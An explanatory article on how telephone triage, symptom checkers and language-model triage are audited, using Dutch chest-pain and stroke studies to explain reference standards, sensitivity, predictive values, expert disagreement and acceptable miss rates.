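# Giving health advice without an examination: what audits of telephone triage and symptom checkers show, and what they mean for testing language models

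## Advice given without seeing the patient: services, decisions and errors

Triage means deciding how urgently a person needs care and from whom. In an emergency department, a nurse does this at the door, looking at the patient and taking a pulse. In remote triage, someone describes the problem over the telephone or types it into a screen, and is advised to call an ambulance, see a doctor that day, wait, or manage at home. Telephone services have worked this way for decades. *The quality, safety and governance of telephone triage and advice services* (Lake, Georgiou and colleagues, 2017) covers the field's systematic reviews, and the oldest study in those reviews dates from 1978. Websites and apps came later, and since the end of 2022 people have also asked chatbots such as ChatGPT the same questions.

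Health systems set up such services largely to take pressure off general practitioners (GPs) and emergency departments. Lake and colleagues cite some estimates that telephone advice alone could handle more than half of out-of-hours calls. The aim is to separate people who need care now from those who can wait or look after themselves, which is a narrower task than diagnosis. A nurse who sends an ambulance to a man with crushing chest pain has made the right decision whether the cause is in his heart or his lungs.

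### One call about chest pain

Dutch researchers have described their country's procedure in unusual detail. On evenings, nights and weekends, Dutch GPs work in large regional cooperatives, where a trained triage nurse answers the telephone and a GP supervises. Most of these cooperatives use the Netherlands Triage Standard (NTS), a decision-support program introduced in 2011. *Acute pijn op de borst op de huisartsenpost* (Manten, van den Bulk and colleagues, 2023), a teaching article for Dutch doctors, puts the number of contacts for chest pain at more than 188,000 a year. It follows three patients, including a 52-year-old man who rings on a Sunday afternoon. The left side of his chest has hurt since the morning, the pain reaches his left shoulder, and he scores it 8 out of 10. His father had a heart attack at 55, and the man is worried about his own heart.

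Every call opens with a check for immediate danger, covering airway, breathing, circulation and consciousness. If a vital function is failing, the nurse sends an ambulance straight away. The nurse checks by asking questions and listening. At the service in Alkmaar, which Manten, Melessen and colleagues (2026) studied in *Marburg Heart Score and INTERCHEST score for telephone triage*, staff recorded how alert the patient was, whether the skin looked normal, flushed, pale or ashen, and whether there was bleeding or noisy breathing.

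The man passes, and the nurse chooses a main complaint from a list of 56, based on the symptom that seems most severe. The choice is easy in his case but can be harder in others, and it matters because each complaint has its own set of questions. Erkelens, Rutten and colleagues (*Accuracy of telephone triage in patients suspected of transient ischaemic attack*, 2020) listened to calls about possible strokes and found that nurses had filed most of them under "neurological deficit" but others under dizziness, headache, fainting or odd behaviour.

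For chest pain, the nurse then asks seven scripted questions in a fixed order: what the pain feels like, how long it has lasted, how bad it is, how it has changed, where it is, whether it spreads, and what comes with it (sweating, nausea, near-fainting). Not every call yields a full set of answers. *Impact of COVID-19 pandemic on the accuracy of telephone triage* reports that, across all main complaints in the NTS, nurses complete about five questions on average before the program produces an urgency level. In Alkmaar, about a third of the 1,254 chest pain records had no entry for the type of pain.

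The rules combine thresholds to turn answers into an urgency level. Stichting NTS's *Verantwoording doorgevoerde aanpassingen in versie 11.20* (2026), a change log from the foundation behind the standard, contains a typical rule for eye complaints: a GP follows up if the patient has at least blurred vision of sudden onset, vomiting and at least mild eye pain. Erkelens and colleagues list the six possible urgency levels and the response for each.

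| Level | Meaning | How soon | Usual response |
|---|---|---|---|
| U0 | Resuscitation: loss of vital functions | Immediately | Ambulance |
| U1 | Life-threatening: unstable vital functions | Within 15 minutes | Ambulance |
| U2 | Emergent: vital functions in danger, or organ damage | As soon as possible, within 1 hour | GP home visit or appointment at the service |
| U3 | Urgent: possible risk of damage, or human reasons | Within 3 hours | GP home visit or appointment at the service |
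| U4 | Non-urgent: marginal risk of damage | Within 24 hours | Appointment or telephone advice |
| U5 | Advice: no risk of damage | No time limit | Telephone advice |

The man's pain scores above 7 and spreads to the shoulder, so he gets a U1, which means an ambulance. The nurse hesitates, though, because the pain gets worse when he uses his left arm. When the nurse asks more questions, he mentions that he helped his daughter move house the day before. The nurse consults the supervising GP, they lower the urgency to U2, and the man comes in to see a doctor.

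Overriding the software like this is a normal part of the work. In the stroke calls that Erkelens and colleagues studied, nurses changed the level in 541 of 1,269, about twice as often upwards as downwards. They did not always record the change in the computer. A nurse might tell the caller that an ambulance was on its way while the system still showed U3. The stored code can therefore differ from the spoken advice, which makes it harder to audit a service from its records.

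At the surgery the GP finds a fit man with good vital signs and a chest muscle that hurts when pressed. The GP diagnoses muscle pain, recommends painkillers and tells him to get in touch if the symptoms change. The pain fades over the following week. When a call ends in telephone advice alone, the nurse has to tell the patient to get in touch if symptoms change, and this instruction matters more because no doctor is about to check the nurse's decision.

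The case predates October 2024, when the foundation revised the chest pain questions, so the same answers might produce a different level today.

### What is missing without an examination

The other two patients in the teaching article show why a telephone assessment can't replace tests and a physical examination. A 67-year-old man woke at four in the morning with heavy pain in the middle of his chest, spreading to both arms, with nausea and sweating. The software gave him a U1, the same as the other patient, a younger man. The ambulance crew's electrocardiogram showed that the older man was having a heart attack, while a doctor who felt the younger man's chest found a strained muscle.

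The third patient, a woman of 78 who spoke little Dutch, came to the desk without calling first. The triage nurse saw that she was clammy and slightly short of breath, felt that something was wrong, and fetched the GP at once. The GP counted 28 breaths a minute and a pulse of 110, heard nothing abnormal in her heart or lungs, and still suspected a heart attack or a clot in the lung. The hospital found a clot. If she had telephoned, the nurse would have had only her limited Dutch and the sound of her breathing to judge by.

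Questions can partly replace some of what an adviser would learn by looking or touching. A nurse can ask what colour the patient's skin is, and for their 2026 study, Manten and colleagues had staff record during triage whether pressing on the chest reproduced the pain. Often someone else is in the room, which helps. Someone other than the patient made the initial call in 963 of the 1,269 stroke calls, about three quarters. But the adviser then hears about the symptoms second-hand.

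Home measurements fill another part of the gap, since many households own a thermometer or a blood pressure cuff. OpenAI's *AI as a Healthcare Ally* (2026) describes a woman in San Francisco whose mother in Indonesia had suddenly lost vision, which the family put down to tiredness. The woman described the symptoms to ChatGPT, which warned of dangerously high blood pressure and a possible stroke. Her mother then measured her blood pressure, found it was high, and went to hospital. Companies choose their own success stories, so this isn't evidence of how often such advice is right, but it shows how one home reading can change a decision.

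A second call two hours later can also help, because it shows whether the pain has eased or spread, or a fever has developed. This works only for problems that can safely wait two hours, and nothing in a phone call can substitute for a blood test for heart damage.

### Who or what gives the advice

In the oldest arrangement, a nurse or doctor gives advice by telephone, usually with the help of software. Lake and colleagues list services of this general kind in Britain, Australia, Sweden, Denmark, the Netherlands and Canada, while the United States has local services but no national government scheme. A clinician can depart from the script, as the Dutch nurse did, and can hear things the script doesn't cover, such as fear or a caller stopping mid-sentence to breathe. The Dutch services can also dispatch an ambulance themselves.

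England's NHS 111 replaced NHS Direct, a nurse-led telephone line that opened in 1998. NHS 111 calls are first answered by call handlers, who are trained to use the triage software but generally have no clinical qualification. They pass some calls to nurses, paramedics or doctors. The advice therefore depends more on the software's questions and rules than it did when nurses answered, and the people who wrote those rules and questions have in effect made many of the decisions in advance.

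A symptom checker is a website or app that asks fixed questions and returns possible diagnoses, a recommended course of action, or both. The user interprets and answers the questions alone, so nobody is there to notice a misunderstanding. Some services combine an automated questionnaire with a clinician. The Dutch online service SmartHealth takes people with chest pain through a decision tree, written with GPs and triage nurses, and then connects them to a doctor by chat or telephone. If the answers point to an emergency, it tells them to ring the out-of-hours service or 112, the emergency number. In an emergency, a symptom checker without staff can only advise the user to call for help.

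A general-purpose large language model (LLM), the kind of program behind ChatGPT, has no fixed list of questions. It is trained on enormous quantities of text to reply to whatever the user types. Someone with chest pain may give a careful history or six words, and may ask how urgent the problem is or only which painkiller to take. The model may or may not ask a question in return, so the opening check for danger happens only if the user volunteers the right facts or the model asks for them. Since July 2026, users in the United States have been able to connect medical records and data from Apple's health app to ChatGPT. This can supply a medication list or recent test results that a caller might forget, but ChatGPT still cannot examine the user.

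OpenAI's *Launching Health in ChatGPT* (2026), published on 23 July, reports that more than 300 million people a week ask ChatGPT health-related questions, far more than any telephone line serves. This is the company's own count and covers only one product. It also includes many questions that are not about triage, such as what a laboratory result means, how to prepare for an appointment, or how to build a healthier routine. The figure does not show how many people are deciding whether to seek care that night.

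### Two ways of being wrong

The course of action an adviser recommends is called the disposition. For the man with the sore muscle, the first disposition was an ambulance, which the nurse and GP changed to an appointment within the hour. An auditor can call either disposition an error only by comparing it with a reference standard, which is whatever the audit treats as the right answer. This may be an expert panel's view, a guideline, or the diagnosis a doctor later made.

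Over-triage is advice more urgent than the reference standard requires. If the standard for this man is what a doctor would do for a strained muscle, the ambulance would have been over-triage. Under-triage is advice less urgent than the standard requires. Suppose he had been having a heart attack, but the nurse heard about the house move, settled on muscle pain and told him to take paracetamol and see his own GP on Monday. That would have been under-triage, caused by the same story about carrying boxes that saved an ambulance trip when the pain was muscular.

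Safety-net advice exists for that second possibility. It tells the patient which changes should make them seek help again, and how soon. The GP's instruction to get in touch if the symptoms changed is a minimal version. More complete advice for a man told by telephone to stay at home would name the changes (pain at rest, sweating, breathlessness, pain spreading to the jaw or the other arm) and tell him to ring 112 immediately if he had any of them. Safety-net advice limits the harm from a wrong disposition if the patient understands it and has time to act.

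The patient bears nearly all the harm of under-triage. Treatment starts late, more heart muscle dies, and the risk of dangerous heart rhythms and of death rises. Over-triage affects more people. It can harm the patient through unneeded admissions, tests and treatment, a danger that *Rationale and design of a cohort study evaluating triage* (Manten, Cuijpers and colleagues, 2020) lists among the reasons for having triage protocols. It also burdens ambulance services and emergency departments, the people waiting for them, and whoever pays the bill.

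Manten and colleagues (2026) argue that in telephone triage of chest pain, a missed urgent case has graver consequences than a false alarm. That is hard to dispute for a single call but less clear over many thousands, because an ambulance sent unnecessarily is unavailable to someone who needs it. An inquiry can usually identify the victim of an under-triaged heart attack, but the victims of over-triage are mostly anonymous because they rarely trace their delay to someone else's call. A service that looks only at its complaints and inquests will therefore find few of them.

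### How researchers check the advice

Researchers audit this kind of advice in several ways. In test calls, someone posing as a real caller phones a service with a scripted illness, and the researchers compare the advice with what the script calls for. In vignette studies, researchers give nurses, symptom checkers or language models the same short written patient descriptions and score the answers. In expert review, clinicians listen to recordings of real calls and judge how the adviser handled them. Outcome studies use medical records to find out what real callers turned out to have, as Erkelens and colleagues did by asking the callers' own GPs for the final diagnosis. Investigations of harm start from a death or serious injury and work back to the earlier advice. Surveys, interviews and service records show whether people understood the advice and whether they followed it.

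## How a triage decision is judged right or wrong

The three usual reference standards (an expert panel's view, a guideline and the later diagnosis) often agree. When they disagree, the same triage decision can count as correct in one study and as an error in another.

### Two callers and three verdicts

Suppose a 66-year-old woman rings because she is sweating and has pressing chest pain that spreads to her left arm. *Telephone triage of patients with chest discomfort* (Wouters, 2020), a doctoral thesis on Dutch out-of-hours calls, found that age, pressing pain, sweating and spreading pain were the strongest predictors of acute coronary syndrome, the group of emergencies that includes heart attacks. The nurse sends an ambulance. At the hospital, the woman's heart tracing and blood tests are normal, and she goes home that evening without a diagnosis.

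A 38-year-old man rings the same night. He has a stabbing pain on the right side of his chest when he twists, and he isn't sweating or short of breath. The nurse asks every question on the screen, tells him to see his GP in the morning, and explains which changes should make him ring back. He is in hospital with a heart attack before morning.

| Reference standard | The woman sent to hospital | The man told to wait |
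|---|---|---|
| Expert panel that doesn't know the outcome | Right | Probably right |
| Guideline | Right | Right, if the rules allow waiting |
| Later diagnosis | Over-triage | Under-triage |

Judged by diagnosis, both decisions were wrong, although most doctors would have made both. This standard depends much less on anyone's opinion of the call, but a diagnosis isn't a level of urgency. *Performance of triage systems in emergency care*, a review of hospital triage, takes the position that no gold standard for true urgency exists. It instead uses death in the emergency department or admission to intensive care as a proxy for high urgency, and discharge home as a proxy for low urgency.

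A patient's condition can also change after the call. *Manchester triage system in paediatric emergency care* raises a similar problem: what doctors learn by the end of a hospital visit may be a poor guide to how urgent the child's condition was on arrival. The 38-year-old man may have had a sore chest wall at ten o'clock and an unrelated heart attack at three.

Some callers' diagnoses are also checked more thoroughly than others'. The woman had a heart tracing and blood tests, while a caller who stays at home and recovers has neither. If that caller had a mild heart attack, it can be recorded as muscle pain, and the adviser's decision is then counted as correct. Studies also lose patients. In Alkmaar, only 280 of the 1,254 eligible chest pain patients whom Manten and colleagues identified gave consent and completed the study.

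Judging a triage decision against a guideline is quick and repeatable, but the verdict can be wrong if the guideline is wrong. *Evaluation of the Marburg Heart Score and INTERCHEST score* reports that the chest pain rules in the Netherlands Triage Standard came from expert consensus, and that nobody validated them before services began using them. Checking a nurse's decision against those rules shows only whether the nurse followed them. If the rules let a man with a stabbing pain on the right side of his chest wait until morning, a nurse who tells him to wait is marked correct even if he is having a heart attack.

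A panel comes closest to judging the decision itself, because its members can work from the information the nurse had. Auditors of online triage have relied heavily on panels. *Challenges in evaluating the accuracy of AI-containing digital triage systems* (Ilicki, 2022) reviews eight articles on systems that patients operate themselves and reports that every study took clinicians' assessments as the right answer. But clinicians disagree with each other, and a single contested label can matter a good deal, as in the dispute over an asthma case in a 2026 test of ChatGPT Health.

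### Reasonable decisions and lucky ones

The nurse who told the 38-year-old man to wait made a reasonable decision and was unlucky. A decision is reasonable if a competent adviser would make it knowing what the caller said and what proper questions would have brought out. A study based only on diagnoses can miss a nurse's failure to ask those questions. If another nurse hears "it hurts when I twist" and recommends paracetamol without asking anything more, the advice will usually be right, because most callers with that complaint have a strained muscle, and the study will count the call as a success.

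*Quality of clinical aspects of call handling at Dutch out of hours* used test calls designed to expose triage decisions that were right by luck. The calls came in sets of parallel cases, in which the answer to one question changed the correct urgency. A nurse who never asks that question gives every caller in the set the same advice, and is right about some of them by accident. On average, staff scored 21% of the agreed standard for asking obligatory questions, yet they reached the appropriate outcome in 58% of calls.

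Auditors can score the reasoning and the result separately. In *Assessing patient safety in a pediatric telemedicine setting*, two doctors reviewed each consultation and rated separately whether the diagnosis was appropriate and whether the decision was reasonable. A third doctor resolved disagreements.

As a rule of thumb, the later diagnosis is a good standard for judging a service but not a single call, because luck matters less over many calls. Nobody can tell from one missed heart attack whether the nurse was careless, but a service that tells a quarter of its heart attack patients to wait has a problem with its questions or its thresholds.

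### What happened to 2,023 callers with chest pain

Wouters applied the later diagnosis to 2,023 people who rang one of nine Dutch out-of-hours services with chest discomfort between 2014 and 2016. The researchers listened to the recordings and then obtained each caller's final diagnosis from the GP's records. An acute coronary syndrome was diagnosed in 227 callers, and another 58 had a different life-threatening condition, such as a clot in the lung or a torn aorta. In total, 285 callers (14%) had a life-threatening condition and 1,738 did not.

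The researchers counted U1 and U2 as high urgency, meaning someone should see the patient within an hour. They compared the software's urgency level with the final level, after any override by the nurse or supervising GP. The counts below are reconstructed from the published percentages, so a cell may be off by one or two.

| Reconstructed counts | Software alone: in danger | Software alone: not in danger | After override: in danger | After override: not in danger |
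|---|---|---|---|---|
| High urgency (U1–U2) | 209 | 999 | 244 | 1,142 |
| Low urgency (U3–U5) | 76 | 739 | 41 | 596 |
| Total | 285 | 1,738 | 285 | 1,738 |

Sensitivity is the share of truly urgent cases that are rated high urgency. For the software alone, it was 209 out of 285, or 0.73. Specificity is the share of non-urgent cases that are rated low urgency. For the software, it was 739 out of 1,738, or 0.43. The software rated 60% of callers high urgency, and choosing the same percentage at random would give a sensitivity of about 0.60 and a specificity of about 0.40.

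Nurses overrode the software in 13% of calls, mostly to raise the urgency. Sensitivity rose to 0.86 and specificity fell to 0.34. With their changes, 35 more dangerous cases were rated high urgency, along with 143 more false alarms, or about four false alarms for each extra dangerous case. The software alone produced nearly five for each dangerous case it caught. Moving 178 low-urgency callers up at random would have caught about 17 dangerous cases, so the nurses were hearing something that the software's questions had missed. Wouters describes nurses forming a "mental image" of the caller to make up for not seeing the patient.

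Even this study relies partly on experts' opinions. In about 15% of calls, the records left the final urgency unclear, so three GPs who didn't know the outcome judged how urgent the case had been. A panel of GPs also decided which of the other diagnoses counted as life-threatening.

Override doesn't always make triage safer. In *Accuracy of urgency allocation in patients with shortness of breath*, Spek, Venekamp and colleagues (2024) repeated the exercise with 1,833 adults who rang two Dutch services in 2020 and 2021, 305 of whom had a life-threatening condition. Nurses changed the software's urgency level in 30% of calls, lowering it more often than raising it. False alarms fell from 596 to 533, but the number of life-threatening cases rated highly urgent also fell, from 170 to 165. Sensitivity was therefore poor both before override (0.56) and after it (0.54). The software had given a low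 urgency to 13 of the 14 callers with anaphylaxis, a severe allergic reaction.

The breathlessness figures come from the pandemic, and severe COVID-19 made up more than a third of the dangerous cases. Spek and colleagues classed an infection as severe if the patient went into hospital or needed oxygen at home within 24 hours of the call. Some of those patients may have been much less ill when they rang, in which case rating their calls as low urgency was reasonable at the time.

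### Why a high urgency says so little about the caller

Sensitivity and specificity describe the service, but a caller or the ambulance crew on its way needs to know how likely real danger is at a given urgency level, which predictive values measure. After override, 244 of the 1,386 chest pain callers with a high urgency were in danger, a positive predictive value of 18%. Of the 637 with a low urgency, 596 were not in danger, a negative predictive value of 94%.

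Before anyone asked a question, the risk was 14%. A high urgency raised it only to 18%, because callers in danger and callers out of danger got high urgencies at similar rates, 86% and 66%. Dividing the first rate by the second gives the positive likelihood ratio, about 1.3. Multiplying the odds of danger before triage by this ratio gives the odds afterwards:

285/1,738 × 1.3 ≈ 0.21, which is a probability of about 18%.

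A test with a likelihood ratio of 10 would have raised the same caller's risk to about 62%. *Validity of the Paediatric Canadian Triage Acuity Scale in a Tertiary Hospital* recommends that triage researchers report likelihood ratios more often, because each ratio combines sensitivity and specificity in one number.

A low urgency rating was somewhat more informative, since 6% of the callers who received one were in danger, compared with 14% of all callers. The negative predictive value of 94% still sounds better than it is, because 86% of all callers were not in danger. Predictive values also depend on the case mix, the proportions of urgent and less urgent problems among the callers. If only 2% of callers had been in danger, nurses with the same sensitivity and specificity would have had a negative predictive value of 99% and a positive predictive value of 3%.

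Readers also have to check what each error rate measures. The 83% "false-positive rate" that *Evaluation of the Marburg Heart Score and INTERCHEST score* reports for the Dutch standard appears to be the share of high-urgency calls that were false alarms. Statisticians usually use that term for the share of callers not in danger whom the software rated as high urgency, which was 57%.

### How far experts agree

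An expert panel is only useful as a standard if its members judge the same call in roughly the same way. *Limited reliability of experts' assessment of telephone triage in primary care patients* (Erkelens, Rutten and colleagues, 2020) tested this with 15 experienced GPs and 135 recorded calls about chest discomfort, 15 of which had ended in a missed acute coronary syndrome. Two experts listened to each call without knowing the outcome. They recognised acute coronary syndromes with a sensitivity of 0.86 and a specificity of 0.51, which means they suspected the condition in about half of the people who didn't have it, even with no caller waiting on the line.

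The experts also judged whether the triage had been safe, and they hardly agreed. The intraclass correlation was 0.16 (95% confidence interval 0 to 0.32). This statistic estimates how much of the variation in ratings comes from real differences between the calls rather than from the raters or chance. A value of 1 means the experts gave each call identical ratings, and 0 means one expert's rating doesn't help predict another's. Researchers commonly treat values below 0.40 as poor agreement.

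The experts rated the triage unsafe in 28% of their ratings. If these were simple yes-or-no judgments, a correlation of 0.16 would mean that two experts agreed on roughly 66% of calls. Two people who rated 28% of calls unsafe at random would agree on about 60%.

When one label dominates, agreement beyond chance can come out low even if raters often agree. This happened in *Evaluating Large Language Model Raters for German Open-Response Clinical Questions* (2026), where doctors marked answers that were mostly wrong. It can explain only a little of the Dutch result, where the split was 28 to 72. A better defence of the experts is that they agreed much more on how urgent the calls were, with a correlation of 0.53. "Safe" is vaguer than "within an hour", so one expert may have been thinking of a skipped question while another was thinking of missing safety-net advice.

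When reviewers disagree this much, one reviewer's verdict on one call is weak evidence, since a colleague might well have decided otherwise. The disagreement also distorts overall error rates, and reviewing more calls won't fix that. Suppose an adviser always picks the best level and a single reviewer picks it nine times in ten. The adviser's measured error rate will be 10% however many calls the reviewer marks.

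Disagreement between clinicians also limits how high a chatbot can be expected to score. In *Single-turn emergency psychiatric triage across 15 frontier AI chatbots*, Weilnhammer, Luettgau and colleagues (2026) had 50 clinicians sort 112 written psychiatric cases into four levels of urgency. Two clinicians who rated the same case agreed 63% of the time on average. A chatbot that matched a single clinician's answers 63% of the time would therefore have done as well as another clinician, even though 63% looks like a failing score.

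Comparisons between services are safer, because the noise lowers both scores, but they require reviewers who don't favour either service. *Safety, efficiency and health-related quality of telephone triage conducted by general practitioners* reports an audit of 1,294 Danish calls, with one assessor per call because the assessments took too long to repeat. The researchers later detected a "similar-to-me" bias, the tendency to rate people like oneself more kindly.

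The obvious reply is to use more experts. If their errors are independent, the reliability of an average of *k* ratings is

*kr* / (1 + (*k* − 1)*r*),

where *r* is the reliability of a single rating. For urgency, with *r* at 0.53, three experts are enough to reach 0.77. For safety, with *r* at 0.16, two experts reach only 0.28 and five reach 0.49. It would take 16 to get past 0.75, which no service could afford for routine audits.

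Clear criteria also help experts agree. In *Comparison of three emergency department triage systems among Thai medical students*, three panels of three emergency physicians each sorted 150 standardised patient cards by the rules of one triage system. No card received three different levels, and when one expert disagreed with the other two, the difference was never more than one level. However, these experts came from the bodies responsible for the systems, and they agreed on how to apply a set of rules to a card, which is easier than agreeing on what a real caller needed.

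Removing unusually harsh or lenient reviewers does little to reduce disagreement. Borgohain and Mariathas (2026), in *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench*, analysed 60,896 doctors' judgments of chatbot answers in HealthBench, OpenAI's test of health conversations. Usually only two doctors graded each case, and they disagreed on 22.5% of cases. Which doctor was grading accounted for just 2.4% of the variation in marks, and excluding seven outlier doctors hardly changed the disagreement rate. Missing context more than doubled the odds of disagreement, so test writers can prevent some of it by supplying the missing facts.

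A panel of physicians cannot always agree on how urgent a case is. In *AcuityBench* (Linzmayer, Lin and colleagues, 2026), a test of how well language models judge urgency, five emergency physicians rated each of 667 cases. On 217 of them, about a third, the physicians disagreed too much to yield a usable answer. A physician who reviewed 20 of the most contested cases accepted the panel's middle rating in only six. It would be a stretch to call the average of five opinions on such a case the right answer. *AcuityBench* leaves the 217 disputed cases out of its accuracy score, which is fair to the models but means that the score covers only the cases on which doctors agree.

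### How many missed cases are acceptable

A service that lets some patients wait cannot avoid every miss, so someone has to decide how many misses are tolerable. In *What is an acceptable risk of major adverse cardiac event*, Than, Herbert and colleagues (2013) asked emergency doctors what rate they would accept. The 1,029 respondents, from the United States, Australia and New Zealand, on average considered 0.1% to 1% acceptable, with individual answers ranging from 0 to 10%. Wouters compared this with the 14% of Dutch callers in danger who received a low urgency rating, and found the gap alarming.

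The two figures have different denominators. The emergency doctors were thinking of the risk among patients they had discharged. The nearest Dutch equivalent is the risk among callers given a low urgency, which was 41 out of 637, or 6%. Those 41 were 2% of all callers. Most of them were not sent away, since 36 were rated U3, which means seeing a GP within three hours. Six per cent is still well above what the emergency doctors would accept, but those doctors had heart tracings and blood tests, which the nurses did not have over the telephone.

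Official policy can accept more risk than doctors do. Since 2018, the American College of Emergency Physicians has accepted a 1% to 2% risk of a major cardiac event in the 30 days after discharge. Samuels, Cocchiarale and colleagues (2022), in *What is the acceptable miss rate for a major adverse cardiac event*, surveyed 126 people at an online emergency medicine conference. Only 31% were comfortable with that level of risk, and half wanted 0.1% or less. The sample is small and self-selected, but the answers resemble those from the same conference three years earlier, before the policy came out. Samuels and colleagues suspect that fear of lawsuits lowers tolerance for risk, and point out that unnecessary admissions cause infections and other harm.

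Surveys that ask only how many missed cases are acceptable encourage people to name a very small number. In *The conundrum of acute chest pain in general practice*, Harskamp, van Peet and colleagues (2018) also asked 313 Dutch GPs how many unnecessary referrals they would accept. About 70% would accept missing 0.1% to 1% of acute coronary syndromes in patients without typical symptoms, and three quarters set a limit of 50 or fewer unnecessary referrals for each true case. Harskamp and colleagues concluded that doctors relying on clinical judgment alone could not meet both targets.

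The reconstructed Dutch counts allow a similar test. If one missed case is as bad as *w* false alarms, the total harm, measured in false alarms, is 76*w* + 999 for the software alone and 41*w* + 1,142 after override. Override is therefore better than the software alone if *w* is above about 4. Giving every caller a high urgency would miss nobody and cause 1,738 false alarms, which is better than triage if *w* is above about 15. Giving nobody a high urgency is better if *w* is below about 5. Telephone triage of this quality therefore makes sense only to someone who thinks a missed case is between about 5 and 15 times as bad as a false alarm.

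Many of the GPs in the survey named ratios above that range, which, taken literally, would mean that every one of these callers should be seen within an hour. No service has enough staff to do that. The calculation is crude because it gives every false alarm the same weight, when in practice a false alarm that takes the last free ambulance does far more harm than one that takes the first. It also treats a three-hour wait as a complete miss. But calling a miss rate unacceptable implies a value for *w*, and it is better to state that value.

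Better questions can also improve the trade-off between unnecessary referrals and missed major events. *Evaluation of the Marburg Heart Score and INTERCHEST score* reports that two short scoring checklists for chest pain would have led to fewer unnecessary referrals than the Dutch standard while missing a similar number of major events.

### What one accuracy figure hides

The simplest measure of accuracy is the share of decisions that match the reference standard. For the 2,023 chest pain callers, it was 47% with the software alone and 42% after nurses overrode some of its decisions. By this measure the nurses made triage worse, even though they caught 35 more people in danger. Rating every caller as low urgency would have been 86% accurate but would have missed all 285 dangerous cases.

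Language models with nearly the same accuracy can also make opposite mistakes. On the 527 clear-cut cases in AcuityBench, two older models, GPT-5-mini and Gemini 2.5 Pro, chose the right level 78.0% and 79.3% of the time. GPT-5-mini's advice was not urgent enough in 16.5% of cases (about 87), compared with 2.5% (about 13) for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Gemini 2.5 Pro over-triaged more often, in 18.2% of cases compared with 5.5% for GPT-5-mini. A health service short of ambulances might reasonably prefer GPT-5-mini, while a patient alone at night might prefer Gemini 2.5 Pro.

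A cautious system can also look incompetent when judged by accuracy. The 15 chatbots that Weilnhammer and colleagues tested were right in only 53% of psychiatric trials, but 97% of their errors overstated the urgency. They under-triaged 23 of 415 emergencies (5.5%), and in all 23 they still advised an assessment within 48 hours.

A separate safety figure helps only if safety is strictly defined. One of the studies in Ilicki's review, a 2020 comparison of symptom-checker apps, counted advice as safe if it was no more than one level less urgent than the expert panel's answer. An app that rated every case one level less urgent than the panel did would have scored 100% for safety.

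## Test calls and real calls in telephone triage

How safe telephone triage appears depends heavily on whether researchers study real patients or test callers. *Safety of telephone triage in out-of-hours care* (Huibers, Smits and colleagues, 2011) reviewed 34 studies published between 1989 and 2009, most of them American or British. It pooled the studies of real calls separately from those in which someone acted out a dangerous illness.

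| Who was calling | Studies | Calls | Safe triage (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| All real callers | 10 | 4,934 | 97% (96.5–97.4) |
| Real callers with an urgent problem | 5 | 1,266 | 89% (86.7–90.2) |
| Test callers with a high-risk script | 10 | about 750 | 46% (42.7–49.8) |

The number of test calls is an estimate from the width of the confidence interval.

Huibers and colleagues counted triage as unsafe if it could harm the patient because the adviser underestimated the urgency or failed to refer. Directing real callers to more urgent care than they needed counted as safe, so a service could have scored 100% on real calls by sending everyone an ambulance. Experts often judged real calls by reviewing them afterwards, whereas researchers decided the correct advice for test calls beforehand. Every high-risk script described someone who needed direct referral, so any lesser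 advice counted as unsafe.

One unusual study pulls down each average. Of the ten studies of all real callers, one looked only at calls that staff had not passed on to a doctor, and found half of them unsafe. Without it, the 97% average rises to 98%. Among the urgent calls, the outlier is a study of ambulance dispatchers and heart attacks, and without it the 89% average rises to 93%. The review's text gives that study's unsafe share as 70% of 245 calls, which must be an error, because that would be about 171 unsafe calls and all five studies together had only about 139. The averages work out if about 70% were safe.

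### How 46% and 97% can both be true

Most people who ring an out-of-hours service are not in danger, and it is hard to under-triage someone who only needs paracetamol. If *p* is the share of callers with an urgent problem, then

overall safety = *p* × safety in urgent calls + (1 − *p*) × safety in the rest.

Suppose 5% of callers are urgent, and the service gives safe advice to 46% of them and 99.7% of the others. Out of 1,000 callers, 50 are urgent, and 27 of those get unsafe advice, as do three of the other 950. With 30 unsafe decisions in 1,000 calls, the service is 97% safe overall, even though more than half of the urgent callers get unsafe advice.

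The overall figure would be the same if the service handled 89% of urgent callers safely and 97.4% of the rest. The 97% figure alone therefore doesn't show whether a service misses more than half of its urgent callers or one in nine.

This can reconcile the two numbers only if urgent calls are rare. If safety in urgent calls is 46%, overall safety can't reach 97% once urgent callers exceed about 5.6% of the total, even if every other call is handled safely. If 10% of callers are urgent, the highest possible overall safety is just under 95%.

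### Seven scripts and 17 Dutch centres

The parallel cases described earlier, which exposed decisions that were right by luck, come from *Quality of clinical aspects of call handling* (Derkx, Rethans and colleagues, 2008). Of the 105 out-of-hours centres then open in the Netherlands, 98 agreed to be candidates for the study. The researchers picked 17 without telling them. Over 12 months, test callers presented seven cases three times to each centre, making 357 calls in total. Afterwards, none of the centres reported having spotted a test call.

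One case was a five-year-old with a fever. The other six formed three pairs:

| Complaint | Self-care version | Version to be seen the same evening |
|---|---|---|
| Adult with a nosebleed | No other signs | Several bruises in the past few hours |
| Adult with a fever | Nothing of note | Took antimalarial tablets irregularly in the past two weeks |
| Five-year-old who is vomiting | No injury | Hit his head a few hours ago |

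A panel of GPs agreed on 9 to 15 questions that staff had to ask in each case. The callers gave the answers only when asked. The caller with the vomiting boy opened by asking whether to give him paracetamol. If the call handler asked about a head injury, the caller thanked them for the reminder and described a fall that afternoon and a swelling on the back of the boy's head.

Two medical students scored each transcript independently. On average, staff asked 21% of the obligatory questions, with centre averages ranging from 15% to 42%. Staff also asked questions that were not obligatory. Many asked the person with the nosebleed about allergies or high blood pressure, which might explain a nosebleed but don't show how urgent it is.

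Staff were right in 58% of the test calls, underestimated the urgency in 41% and overestimated it in 1%. In the four self-care cases, they were right 94% to 100% of the time. In the three cases that needed a doctor that evening, they were right in 2% of calls for the nosebleed, 22% for the fever and 2% for the vomiting. Those percentages work out to about 13 correct decisions out of 153, although the paper's text gives 17. The overall 58% therefore depends on the mix of cases. Urgent cases made up 43% of the test calls, and if they had made up 5%, the same staff would have been right about 92% of the time.

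Seven of the 17 correct decisions look accidental, because Derkx and colleagues could find no clinical reason for them in the calls. One call handler did learn about the bruises and said there might be something wrong with the caller's blood, but suggested seeing a doctor the following week.

Advice for people staying at home was also poor. On average, staff gave 40% of the items that the panel wanted on home care and on when to call back. The average ranged from 26% for the adult with a fever to 56% for the nosebleed. Some staff gave almost 90% of the items and others gave none. This matters because staff told nearly everyone to stay at home, including most of the callers who needed a doctor that evening.

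These results are old. The study appeared three years before the Netherlands Triage Standard was introduced, and *Veiligheid en doelmatigheid van telefonische triage op de Nederlandse huisartsenpost* (Huibers, Smits and colleagues, 2016) describes Dutch triage as having become more professional since the early years.
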